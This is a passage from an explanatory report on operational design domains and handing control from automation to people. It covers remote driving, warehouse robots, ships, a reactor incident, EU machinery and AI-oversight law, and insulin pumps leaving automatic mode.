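If DeepTake predicts a slow or poor takeover, the car can warn the driver to pay less attention to the other task. That seems more useful than discovering only when the fog appears that the driver is not ready. The car could also slow down earlier or prepare to stop without the driver. But the predictor is a learned model, so it may be less reliable for people or situations unlike those in its training data.

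### A driver in another building

If nobody in the car can take over, a remote operator may be able to help. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a wireless connection. In remote assistance, the operator only gives information or advice, such as confirming that a route is clear, and the ADS keeps driving.

A remote driver goes through most of the same steps as a person in the car, but with a poorer view. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, explain that remote drivers rely on video and cannot feel the car's movements. Delay and poor picture quality make it harder to stay aware of the surroundings. If the image and the driver's command take a quarter of a second in total to travel, a car at 50 km/h moves about 3.5 metres in that time, plus the distance it covers while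 the driver reacts.

Hans and colleagues studied remote drivers on public roads in Las Vegas between August 2023 and October 2024. The cars belonged to Vay, a company that supported the study and employed two of its three authors. The researchers counted events such as braking harder than 2.5 m/s² and measured how many kilometres drivers covered per minute.

Remote drivers' control of the vehicle improved until they had driven about 600 kilometres. Their average speed rose mainly over the first 300 kilometres and levelled off from 400 kilometres at 21 to 25 km/h (0.35 to 0.42 kilometres per minute). Detailed training for the specific ODD had advantages over the other training methods. An experienced driver may therefore still need a lot of practice before driving remotely. But a higher average speed doesn't necessarily mean safer driving. The study also measured ordinary remote driving, so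 it doesn't show how quickly an operator can take over a car that has just met something it cannot handle.

The connection can also fail, so Brettin and colleagues would limit remote driving to conditions in which the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. They call these conditions the teleoperation ODD and combine them with the ADS's own ODD.

| Current conditions | Who may drive |
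|---|---|
| Inside both ODDs | Either the ADS or the operator, and control can pass in both directions |
| Outside the ADS's ODD but inside the teleoperation ODD | The operator |
| Outside both ODDs | Neither, except perhaps in an emergency such as a disaster rescue |

A car approaching roadworks outside its own ODD can hand over to a remote operator, provided the roadworks lie inside the teleoperation ODD. It should hand over before leaving its own ODD, so that it can still stop by itself if no operator takes over. The operator could later drive out of the teleoperation ODD without noticing, so that boundary needs a monitor too.

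The main advantage is that the manufacturer no longer has to guarantee the connection, which depends on mobile phone masts it doesn't control. The proposal doesn't address how long a car may have to wait for an operator.

### When many cars ask at once

A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, but a remote assistant can serve many, because most cars need no help at any given moment. This works as long as requests for help come at different times. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic signals while their requests for confirmation piled up.

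Suppose a fleet has 300 cars that each ask for help once an hour, each request takes a minute to answer, and ten people are on duty. On average, five of the ten people are busy. If the requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula suggests that about 96% are answered immediately.

Then the power fails, and each car meets a dark signal after every five minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. Answering every request without delay would take about 50 people. The ten on duty can answer only ten requests per minute, so each of the 300 cars gets an answer once every 30 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for 25, so about 250 cars are waiting at junctions at any moment.

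Stopping is cautious and might be the right choice for any one car, but together the stopped cars could block traffic and delay emergency vehicles. The usual methods for choosing a time budget help little here because they account for only one car and one person, and the delay comes from the queue.

The company could keep dozens of extra people on call, which is expensive for an event that may happen once in several years. Or it could let the cars treat most dark signals as stop signs without requesting help. If they requested help at only one signal in ten, about six of the ten people would be busy on average and the queue would largely disappear. The cars would then have to determine on their own which junctions are safe to cross.

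## Does the idea work for industrial machines?

Factories restricted where and how machines could run long before anyone wrote an ODD for a car. An ODD is still useful to them once a learned model handles some of a machine's perception or decisions. But a warehouse robot rarely needs a person to take over within seconds, because it can stop within two metres and wait for help. In a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor, stopping can itself cause an accident, and handing control to a person can be as delicate as it is on a motorway.

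### What factories already had

Under ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machine safety, engineers begin a risk assessment by determining the "limits of the machinery". The examples below are for an imaginary welding robot.

| Limit | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Operating modes, users and their training, foreseeable misuse | Trained operators, one of whom may climb in to free a jammed part |
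| Space | Range of movement, room for people | The arm reaches 2.5 m inside a fenced cell |
| Time | Working life of the machine and its parts | New brakes after 10,000 hours |
| Other | Materials, cleanliness, temperature, weather | Steel sheet up to 3 mm thick, indoors, 5 to 40 °C |

Manufacturers also state the machine's intended use in its instructions. Together, the limits and the intended use look a lot like an ODD, because the manufacturer chooses them and they cover the environment as well as the machine. But engineers use them mainly at the design stage, and afterwards the factory has to stay within them.

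An interlock enforces one limit while the machine is running. When someone opens the gate of the welding cell, a switch cuts the power to the arm. The interlock is an ODD monitor with a single attribute, "nobody in the cell", and a very reliable sensor. But the switch only detects whether the gate is open, so it gives no warning if a worker is still inside when a colleague closes it.

Suppose the factory adds a camera and a learned model that finds parts in a bin. The model may do worse when sunlight reaches the bin or a supplier changes its packaging. An engineer who knows motors and gearboxes would have no reason to list either among the machine's limits. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* therefore extends SAE's definition of an ODD from driving to any AI system, and argues that a written ODD helps developers check whether their training data represent the conditions the machine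 will meet. It suggests that a mobile robot's ODD might require a work area free of people, hazardous substances and other machines.

So the ODD adds conditions that affect the model, and the expectation that the machine will check them as it works. It adds little for a caged robot that repeats a fixed movement, because the fence already does most of what an ODD would do. Fraunhofer counts such robots as examples of high automation in a very restricted domain.

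### A definition that includes performance

Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, offer a definition for computing systems in general. They describe a system's situation as a pair $(u, c)$, where $c$ is the context and $u$ is the utility, a measure of how useful the system is in meeting its requirements. The ODD of a system $S$ is the set of pairs that satisfy the requirements $R$, the constraints $B$ and the intended context $C$ for which its designers built it:

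$$ODD_S = \{(u,c) \mid (u,c) \text{ satisfies } (R,B,C)_S,\ c \in C,\ u \in U\}.$$

Here $U$ is the range of possible utilities. An ODD for a car usually either permits or forbids a given amount of rain. Under this definition, however, the same context can be inside the ODD when people demand little of the system and outside it when they demand more.

The paper's example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send readings by radio to a central gateway. The network can deliver up to 30 packets per second with little interference (0 to −10 dB on the paper's scale), but only 10 with heavy interference (−30 dB). A demand for 20 packets per second is therefore inside the ODD when interference is low and outside it at −30 dB.

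The network also has three power settings, each of which covers part of the ODD. More power overcomes interference but drains the batteries.

| Demand | Interference | Setting chosen | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 packets per second | −5 dB | Minimum | 5 to 8 years |
| 20 packets per second | −5 dB | Medium | 3 to 5 years |
| 5 packets per second | −28 dB | Maximum | 1 to 3 years |

In a self-adaptive system, software switches between settings, as a human operator would in an ordinary system. This suggests that industrial machines could usefully respond to new conditions by changing to a suitable configuration before stopping or calling anyone.

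Weyns and Andersson hold that every piece of software has an ODD, whether or not anyone has written it down, whereas SAE International treats the ODD as something a manufacturer declares. They concede that a learned system's ODD may be difficult to determine in advance, because a neural network will produce answers for inputs outside its training data, and nobody can fully guarantee the precision of those answers. An ODD that nobody can specify is little help to an engineer who has to program a monitor.

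The second half of their paper proposes systems that extend their own ODDs. When such a system detected a novelty, it would go to a safe state, find new software components and reconfigure itself. They call the architecture explorative and partly speculative. In a machine that can injure people, this architecture would also undermine the safety assessment, which relies on someone having examined the limits before the machine runs.

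### A mobile robot in a warehouse

In this invented example, a robot carries pallets between shelves at up to 1.5 m/s. A laser scanner near the floor stops it if anything comes within 2 m of its front, and a camera with a learned model looks for people and for obstacles above the scanner's beam.

| ODD attribute | Permitted values | Source | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dry, level concrete | Wheel-slip sensor, staff reports of spills | Any reported spill on the route, or repeated slipping |
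| Lighting | At least 100 lux | Light sensor beside the camera | Below 100 lux for two seconds; re-entry above 130 |
| Aisle width | At least 2 m | Laser scanner and site map | Any narrower reading that persists for one second |
| People | Trained staff only, at most three within 10 m | Camera, door badges | A fourth person, or a visitor's badge in the hall |

The sensors vary in quality. A light sensor is cheap and accurate. Wheel slip reveals a wet floor only once the robot is on it, a problem cars also have with ice. The camera can count people but cannot show whether they are trained, so checking that condition depends on the doors and on visitors wearing their badges.

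The stopping distance decides what should happen at an exit. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s² on a dry floor, it needs

$$d = 1.5 \times 0.3 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1} \approx 1.6 \text{ metres}$$

and comes to rest in 1.8 seconds. That fits inside the scanner's 2 m. If a wet floor halves the braking, the distance grows to 2.7 m, and the robot could hit a person whom the scanner had detected correctly. At 1.2 m/s it would need only 1.8 m, but the table above does not tie speed to the condition of the floor, so the robot has to stop.

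After it stops, the robot sends the floor supervisor a message with the attribute and the reading. The supervisor mops the floor or replaces the lamp, checks that nobody is standing in the robot's path, and restarts it. If this takes six minutes, the warehouse loses six minutes of one robot's work. With 40 robots that each stop once every two hours, the stops create 120 minutes of work per hour, which would occupy two supervisors full time.

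The motorway feature from earlier sections looks very different.

| | Motorway feature | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Control over conditions | Almost none | The site can fix lights, mark floors and close aisles |
| If nobody responds | Standstill after 19 s and 524 m | Standstill after 1.8 s and 1.6 m |
| Place of the stop | Possibly a live traffic lane | Usually an aisle |
| Who responds | The person in the driver's seat | A supervisor who looks after many robots |
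| Cost of a slow response | Danger to the car and those behind it | Mostly lost time |

The robot doesn't need a time budget, because it reaches its safe state before it requests help. It can treat an unknown reading as an exit, which would be intolerable in a car, and it can work with a much noisier model monitor. If the monitor gives two false alarms an hour, and the robot pauses for ten seconds each time, checks again and moves on, it loses about 0.6% of its working time. A driver who got two needless takeover requests an hour would probably switch the feature off.

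Stopping can also be hazardous in industrial settings. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit blocks an escape route, so the site needs zones that robots must leave before stopping. A failed lighting circuit could also stop every robot in the hall at once, much as the San Francisco power cut stopped Waymo's cars.

As on the road, the model can fail inside the ODD. Suppose a parked forklift has its forks raised to chest height, above the scanner's beam, and the camera's model does not recognise them. A second scanner mounted higher up would probably protect the robot better than a more detailed ODD. The safest arrangement is for the learned model to choose routes and a simple, independent device to prevent collisions, since an error by the model then causes a delay rather than an injury. If the model itself has to prevent collisions, the warehouse has the same measurement problems as carmakers.

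### Aircraft, trains and ships

Regulators in aviation and shipping have borrowed the term "operational design domain" but apply it to a smaller unit than carmakers do.

| Sector | Term for the whole machine or system | What the ODD describes |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles (SAE) | None separate from the ODD | A driving automation system or one feature of it |
| Aviation (EASA) | Operational domain | The learned component |
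| Ships (IMO) | Operational envelope | One system or function of the ship |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws this distinction in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The operational domain covers the complete AI-based system, and the ODD covers the component that contains the learned model. Developers have to trace the ODD to the operational domain. For a landing aid, the operational domain might list approach angles and visibility, while the ODD would add image brightness and blur. Giving the model its own description partly answers Ryan and McDermid's complaint that people and neural networks divide up the world differently. But that description may still be wrong, as the weak monitors in the runway experiment suggest.

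Railway automation is graded from 0 to 4, with grade 4 trains running without staff on board. Like SAE's levels, the grades mainly describe who does what, not the operating conditions. Fraunhofer treats driverless metros as another case of high automation in a narrow domain, and asks whether a driverless train needs an isolated, monitored route or could run in the open. Like airport shuttles, most driverless metros run on isolated routes, with fenced tracks and often platform doors. A main-line train that has to recognise a cow on the track would need something closer to a car's ODD.

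The most detailed version of the idea is for ships. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Governments may apply it voluntarily from 1 July 2026. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

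IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* gives each autonomous or remotely operated system an ODD, based on a risk assessment, with limits such as maximum wind speed and wave height. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which contains all those ODDs. If one system leaves its ODD but the ship is still inside its envelope, the code calls this a degraded state. The ship must enter a predefined fallback state only when it can't stay within the envelope.

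Suppose a ship has a camera-based lookout whose ODD requires two nautical miles of visibility. If fog cuts visibility to half a mile, the lookout is outside its ODD. If the ship's design allows it to continue on radar at reduced speed, the ship is degraded but still within its envelope, and nobody has to take over. If the radar then fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and might anchor or hold position. A car could use the same two-step scheme, and the restricted domains that Colwell proposed for damaged cars are similar.

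The maritime ODD also includes internal events such as component failures, so a breakdown that the designers foresaw can fall inside the domain. UN Regulation No. 157 instead treats failures as a separate trigger. Anyone who moves between the two industries will have to check which meaning a document uses.

Unlike ISO 34503, the maritime code covers monitoring. Each system should be able to detect whether its current state meets its ODD, but the code sets no accuracy or speed for the check. Crew and remote operators should always be "able and prepared to take over", with "ample time" to understand the situation, but the code doesn't specify how long that is. The code also addresses workload. If a remote operator approved for one ship is to control a second, the assumptions behind the approval may need to be reviewed.

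NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* argues that several of the code's principles do not work in practice. It says that either people are no longer at the core of the ship's operation, despite what the IMO claims, or the ship isn't really autonomous. This objection has force for a ship that crosses an ocean with nobody watching, but less for one that sails itself in open water and calls a remote operator well before it reaches port, because planning the exit from the operational design domain hours ahead leaves plenty of time for the operator to take over.

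### Where stopping is dangerous

A ship in a narrow channel cannot just switch off its engine, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. A train can usually stop, but if it is on fire in a tunnel, it should try to leave the tunnel first. The maritime code therefore provides for more than one fallback state and, depending on the risk, may require more than one independent fallback to be available at any time.

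Process plants have this problem continuously. Take a chemical reactor holding 5,000 kg of liquid that needs about 2 kJ to warm each kilogram by one degree. The reaction releases 200 kW of heat, which the cooling system removes. If the controller "stops" by closing the cooling valve, the temperature rises at

$$\frac{200}{5{,}000 \times 2} = 0.02\ \text{°C per second},$$

or 1.2 °C per minute. With 24 °C to spare, the plant seems to have 20 minutes. But many reactions speed up as they get hotter. If this one doubles its rate for every 10 °C, the margin lasts only about ten minutes. A nuclear reactor has a similar difficulty even after the chain reaction has ended, because its fuel goes on producing heat and needs cooling.

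Ten minutes is far longer than a driver gets, but the operator may need all of it to work out why the controller could not continue. The switch to manual can also disturb the process. Suppose automatic control has the cooling valve 70% open, while the manual setting is still at 40% from last week. If the operator switches to manual, the valve moves to 40% and the reactor starts to heat up. Control engineers avoid this with "bumpless transfer", in which the manual setting follows the automatic one until the switch.

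When a learned controller leaves its ODD, perhaps because the raw material has changed, it can hand over to a conventional controller instead of a person. The conventional controller performs less well, but engineers understand it, and an independent shutdown system backs up both controllers. The operator then has time to investigate while the plant keeps running.

In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) regard the transfer of control between machine and human as the main test of whether a nuclear plant can adopt high automation. They define five levels of automation, which do not match SAE's. At their Level 3, human and machine share control, and the human intervenes when a "fallback trigger" occurs, such as an automation fault, an exceeded safety margin or a departure from the design envelope. At their Level 4, the machine is in control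 under constant human supervision, whereas a car at SAE's Level 4 must operate without human supervision.

They use a hazard analysis method called STPA to examine how each control action could be unsafe if omitted, performed wrongly, mistimed or ended too soon. Some of the resulting hazards are familiar from cars, such as the machine missing a trigger or requesting a takeover after the critical phase has begun. Others have no counterpart in the driving rules discussed so far. A human may hand control to the machine even though a trigger is showing, take over needlessly without understanding the state of the plant, or begin a takeover and not finish it. The machine may also fail to step in when the human is incapacitated.

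The analysis lists possibilities without experiments or probabilities, so it can't show that transfers are riskier than leaving either party in charge. The paper also assumes that AI is suitable for reactor control in principle. It is useful as a checklist, and it proposes trying the method next on a real procedure such as automated reactor start-up.

Mascherona and colleagues illustrate an incomplete transfer with an April 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, a US power station. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft notice *Operator Performance Issues Involving Reactivity Management at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) describes it in more detail. Unit 1 was running at about 20% power, but its neutron instruments showed about 30%, and technicians were about to correct them. The plant's automatic control system used the same instruments to position the control rods, so the procedure required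 an operator to put rod control in manual before the correction.

A technician told the operator that they were ready to place the system in manual. The operator replied that it was in manual, and nobody moved the switch. When the technicians adjusted the instruments, the automatic system withdrew the control rods for about 38 seconds, which raised the reactor's power. The reactor then shut down automatically because of high power and high coolant pressure. The operators didn't have enough time to finish diagnosing the problem and correct it by hand.

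The transfer had never started, so "incomplete" slightly understates the failure. The case involved no learned model and no ODD exit, and the takeover was planned, with no time pressure. That it failed even under these conditions makes hurried takeovers more worrying. A cheap remedy would be to make the next step depend on the actual position of the switch instead of on what people tell each other. The independent shutdown system ended the event without needing anyone's attention.

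### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, it applies from 20 January 2027, after a correction moved the date from 14 January.

The regulation requires manufacturers to determine the limits of a machine, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It uses this older vocabulary rather than the term "operational design domain". If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour", its control system must also not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

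An autonomous mobile machine, such as the warehouse robot, must also have a supervisory function where relevant. The function must alert a supervisor to current or impending situations that are unforeseen or dangerous and require intervention. This alert is the closest thing in the regulation to a takeover request. The supervisor may use the function only to stop or start the machine remotely or move it to a safe position. Some car companies go much further and drive cars remotely. The machine must not run unless the supervisory function is active.

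Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For the chemical reactor, a manufacturer would have to read that last requirement as halting the AI while something else keeps the cooling on.

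Article 14 doesn't mention an ODD either, but refers to the system's intended purpose. The nearest thing in the Act is Article 10, which requires training data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. An ODD describes much the same thing, but Article 10 binds the developer before the sale and doesn't require the machine to detect when the setting changes.

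Until July 2026, Article 14 was due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then moved machinery to the part of the Act that leaves detailed requirements to each sector's own law. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

| Rule | What it covers | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | New machines | 20 January 2027 |
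| Article 14, directly | High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, directly | High-risk AI in certain other products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machines | By 2 August 2028 |

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI and the machine. The requirements are due to return in the Commission's text, which must reflect the Act's rules on oversight, data, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The Commission could use that text to require a written ODD, but the amendment does not oblige it to.

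Much will also depend on which models the rules cover. The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for convenience or to optimise performance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In the warehouse, the definition would probably exclude a model that only chooses efficient routes but include one that has to detect raised forks. The Machinery Regulation's phrase "self-evolving behaviour" is harder to apply, because many manufacturers train a model once and freeze it before delivery. Such a model no longer evolves, but it can still fail to recognise a forklift it encounters.

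## Does the idea work for machines in the home?

The warehouse supervisor can replace a lamp, mop the floor and keep visitors out, but a home has nobody in that role. Families move the sofa, leave cables across the hall and have toddlers visit. *AnyUser* (2026), which presents a way to direct household robots with sketches, says homes are harder for robots than factories mainly because the surroundings vary, people are close by and users lack technical training. A robot that stays for months also has to cope with new furniture and changes in lighting.

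The manufacturer has to write one ODD for a huge number of homes that its engineers will never see. Carmakers can take ODD attributes from ISO 34503, but there seems to be no widely used equivalent for rugs, stairs, glass doors and pets, so each company chooses its own terms and puts many of them in the manual. Robot vacuum cleaners largely avoid the problem because their task is limited. *AnyUser* points out that they typically move only across flat floors and use fairly simple methods to avoid obstacles.

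### A lawnmower's domain

A robotic lawnmower is a harder case because it has blades and works outdoors. The conditions in this example ODD are invented but typical of what a manual might contain.

| ODD attribute | Permitted values | Can the mower sense it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working area | Inside the marked lawn | Yes, with a boundary wire or satellite positioning |
| Slope | Up to 35% (about 19°) | Yes, with a tilt sensor |
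| Rain | None | Yes, once drops reach its rain sensor |
| Time of day | Daylight | Yes, with a clock or light sensor |
| Objects on the grass | No toys, hoses or branches | Partly; a bumper detects a football but may ride over a hose |
| People and animals | No children or pets on the lawn | Partly, if it has a camera; otherwise only the manual covers this |
| Blades | Undamaged | No, only the manual covers this |

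The mower can easily check the first four conditions. It has the most trouble checking the most important condition, that no children or pets are present, so the owner has to enforce it. If the mower runs 100 times in a summer and the owner checks the lawn properly before 95% of runs, five runs start without a proper check, and the mower cannot detect which five.

In a 2021 study, Rasmussen and colleagues used dead hedgehogs to test how well 18 models of robotic mower detect small animals. No model detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected the young ones at all. Some models caused severe damage while others consistently caused none, which suggests that the design of the blades and housing can protect an animal that the sensors miss. The results may not apply to newer mowers that have cameras, but a camera with a learned model can also miss animals.

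The fallback is much easier than the detection. Like the warehouse robot, the mower can stop and then wait, in this case until the owner comes home. But the owner may then restart it without finding out why it stopped, since nobody has trained them to check.

### What appliance and robot standards require

Appliance standards mostly cover physical hazards and leave limits on the surroundings to the instructions. IEC 60335-2-107, the international safety standard for robotic lawnmowers, requires a manual stop control and sensors that stop the blades when somebody lifts the machine. These work even if the mower can't detect what went wrong. The European version of the general appliance standard, EN 60335-1, also prescribes wording about users, which is why many manuals allow children aged eight and over to use the appliance if someone supervises or instructs them. This condition is much like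 an ODD attribute, except that a vacuum cleaner can't check its user's age.

ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots, comes closer to the ODD. It covers robots that do chores or fetch things, robots that people wear to help them move, and robots that carry people. Manufacturers have to consider emergency stops, automatic protective stops, limits on the robot's operating space, speed and force, and the harm that a wrong autonomous decision could cause. The standard gives them headings for a risk assessment but no detailed list of household conditions with values, and it sets no limit on how unreliable a learned model may become before the robot must stop.

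A stop may also be dangerous for a robot that has to balance. If a 30 kg humanoid loses power and its centre of mass falls by 0.85 metres, it releases about

$$30 \times 9.8 \times 0.85 \approx 250 \text{ joules},$$

as much as a 10 kg sack dropped from about 2.5 metres. Such a robot needs a controlled way to sit or kneel before it switches off, and it may need to put down a pan of hot water first. In Europe, a home robot that counts as machinery also falls under the Machinery Regulation.

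### An insulin pump that hands back control

The automated insulin pump is probably the best-documented home machine that hands control back to a person. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. Too little raises their blood glucose, and too much can lower it until they lose consciousness. An automated system measures glucose with a sensor under the skin and adjusts the pump. If the automation fails, stopping the insulin is unsafe, so the pump needs a fallback that keeps delivering it.

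The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial system of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. It is called a "hybrid" because its automatic mode, called Auto Mode, adjusts only the background insulin. The user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal so the pump can deliver a larger dose, or bolus.

The 670G doesn't use a large learned model. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, its controller is of the proportional-integral-derivative type, which engineers have used in factories for decades. In its textbook form, such a controller sets the dose rate $u$ from the gap $e$ between measured and target glucose:

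$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int e(t)\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The three terms respond to how large the gap is now, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The pump's history is therefore good evidence about handovers at home, but little evidence about whether a machine can detect that a neural network has become unreliable.

When Auto Mode detects that its data may be unreliable, it first switches to Safe Basal, a constant insulin rate based on the user's past needs. Medtronic's support page *Safe Basal* lists what triggers the switch.

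| Trigger | Kind of check |
|---|---|
| No sensor reading for more than 5 minutes | Missing data |
| A finger-prick test differs from the sensor by 35% or more | Two measurements disagree |
| The sensor may be reading too low | Suspected sensor fault |
| Insulin at its maximum for 4 hours | Controller stuck at its upper limit |
| Insulin at its minimum for 2.5 hours | Controller stuck at its lower limit |

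The last two are particularly useful because they don't require a list of everything that could go wrong. If the pump has been at its insulin delivery limit for four hours, something is probably wrong with the sensor, the tubing or the controller's assumptions about the person, even if the pump can't identify which. A household robot could use a similar check, such as how long it has pushed against a door without moving it.

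The user usually resolves the problem by doing a finger-prick test and entering the result. If the problem persists for 90 minutes, the pump leaves Auto Mode and returns to the rates programmed for manual use. That is much longer than the ten seconds allowed in a car, but shorter than a night's sleep. If the sensor's signal disappears at 1 a.m., the constant rate starts soon after 1:05 and an alert follows at about 1:30. If the user sleeps through the alert, the pump goes into Manual Mode at about 2:35, and the automation is still off when they wake up.

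Some alarms, including those for blocked insulin flow and prolonged high glucose, end Auto Mode without this intermediate stage. Users would most like the automation to work when glucose is high, but glucose that stays high despite extra insulin may mean the insulin isn't reaching the body. A controller that kept increasing the dose could then cause a dangerous low once the blockage cleared.

According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, a user who wants the pump to suspend insulin when glucose is low has to turn that feature back on after an automatic exit. Someone who assumed it was still on would have less protection than before they used Auto Mode. The manual rates may also be out of date, because a person who has spent weeks in Auto Mode has had little chance to test them. Bumpless transfer here would mean keeping the low-glucose protection on through the switch.

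### How often the pump left Auto Mode, and who gave up

*Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months at home. The pump left Auto Mode 5.8 times per child per week, or about once every 29 hours. Most exits followed prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed finger-prick test to calibrate the sensor. Even so, the children's glucose was in the target range 65% of the time, up from 56% in the two weeks before, and none had an episode of severe low glucose. The trial had no control group, and the researchers included Medtronic employees.

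Use of Auto Mode tended to decline. Among 31 people aged 14 to 26 in an earlier 670G trial, it fell from 87% of the time to 72% over three months, according to *Optimizing Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy in Adolescents and Emerging Adults* (2018). *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, a study of 71 children in ordinary care, found that use fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. Ten of the children stopped using the system.

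Many users of the 670G gave up its Auto Mode altogether. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who started on the pump at a clinic. By 12 months, 26 of them (33%) had stopped using Auto Mode, 22 of those within the first three months. Sixteen of the 26 blamed the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports. Another five people agreed to take part but never came back, and if they had all stopped too, the share would be 37%.

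By contrast, 102 of the 105 children in Forlenza and colleagues' trial chose to continue with the pump afterwards. The two groups differ in age, and agreeing to continue isn't the same as using Auto Mode for a year. Still, the trial gave families training, regular visits and phone calls, so its results probably overstate how well an ordinary household would manage. A company that tests a home robot with enthusiastic volunteers and engineers on call should expect the same bias.

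Medtronic redesigned the algorithm partly because users had cited frequent exits and calibration requests as reasons for quitting. The new version also delivers correction doses automatically, up to every five minutes, and can respond more strongly when it detects a meal. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* (Bombaci, Passanisi and colleagues, 2025) describes the commercial product, the 780G, as combining the older type of controller with fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules for conditions that are true to a degree, so the system still isn't a large learned model.

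*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) tested the new algorithm on 157 people aged 14 to 75 for about 90 days, again without a control group.

| | 670G, Forlenza and colleagues | New algorithm, Carlson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 105, aged 7 to 13 | 157, aged 14 to 75 |
| Exits per person per week | 5.8 | 1.2 |
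| Time in automatic mode | 81% (median) | 95% (mean) |
| Common reasons for exits | High glucose, failed sensor check, missed calibration | User switched it off, missed calibration, expired sensor |

The drop from 5.8 to 1.2 exits exaggerates the effect of the redesign, because the second group was older and about half already used an automated system. About a quarter of the exits occurred between midnight and 6 a.m., which is a quarter of the day, so in any given hour people were about as likely to lose the automation while asleep as while awake.

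In a fairer comparison, a crossover study had the same 113 adolescents and young adults use both algorithms. *Study Compares MiniMed 780G and MiniMed 670G Algorithms* reports that the 670G added more than an hour and a half a day in the target range, and the newer 780G more than two hours. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, the 780G also produced fewer alerts, and time spent at low glucose was similar, so the reduction in alerts did not make it less safe on that measure.

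People seem more likely to keep using later systems. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that people using the 780G and three rival systems typically spent over 80% of their time in automatic mode. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*, a study of another pump, the Omnipod 5, found that nine people stopped using it within a year, out of about 100 judging by the study's adverse event rates. Two of the nine stopped because of safety concerns related to their own errors, and four people in the study still had alarm fatigue. The improvement came from better automation and a less demanding sensor routine, and had little to do with making people better at taking over.

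### When the user leaves the domain

Both pumps depend on the user announcing meals, a condition that neither can observe directly. If the user eats a sandwich without announcing it, the pump doesn't deliver the meal dose, and glucose rises. The sensor, tubing and controller may all work correctly, but the user has taken the system outside the conditions it was designed for.

*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) uses this example to study AI-enabled systems that work closely with people. In the paper, an operational deviation occurs when people use a system in a way it was not designed for and so put it in a state that is untested or not known to be safe. The proposed framework learns what normal operation looks like, monitors the system's data, and raises an alert when the data differ too much from normal.

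The researchers used data from people who ate snacks without a meal dose of insulin while wearing an automated insulin system. They took glucose and insulin readings from half an hour before each snack to two hours after it, and compared them with readings from the following two and a half hours. An algorithm turned each pair of signals into a greyscale image, and a small neural network for each person learned to distinguish the snack images from the later ones.

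Only five of the 12 people who completed the original study had enough data. The networks classified between 60% and 69% of the images correctly. Since each class had the same number of images, guessing would score 50%. The researchers made 1,555 snack images from the 55 snacks these five people ate, or about 28 per snack. If images of the same snack appeared in both the training and test sets, the networks' scores would be too high.

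The result would not support a useful alarm. Suppose a person eats one unannounced snack every two days, and a detector correctly classifies 65% of the two-and-a-half-hour stretches with a snack and 65% of those without. Over two days it would check about 19 stretches and give about six false alarms, and only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. The network also needs data from the two hours after the snack, so glucose may already have risen by the time the alarm sounds.

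Ngabonziza and colleagues say they aim to detect "unknown-unknowns", problems that nobody anticipated, but they tested detection of one known deviation. They chose missed meals in advance and trained the networks on examples. They plan to adapt the method to automated cars but have not yet tried it there. Their broader point, that the user's behaviour should count among the operating conditions, is still a good one for home machines.

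### Robots that ask for help

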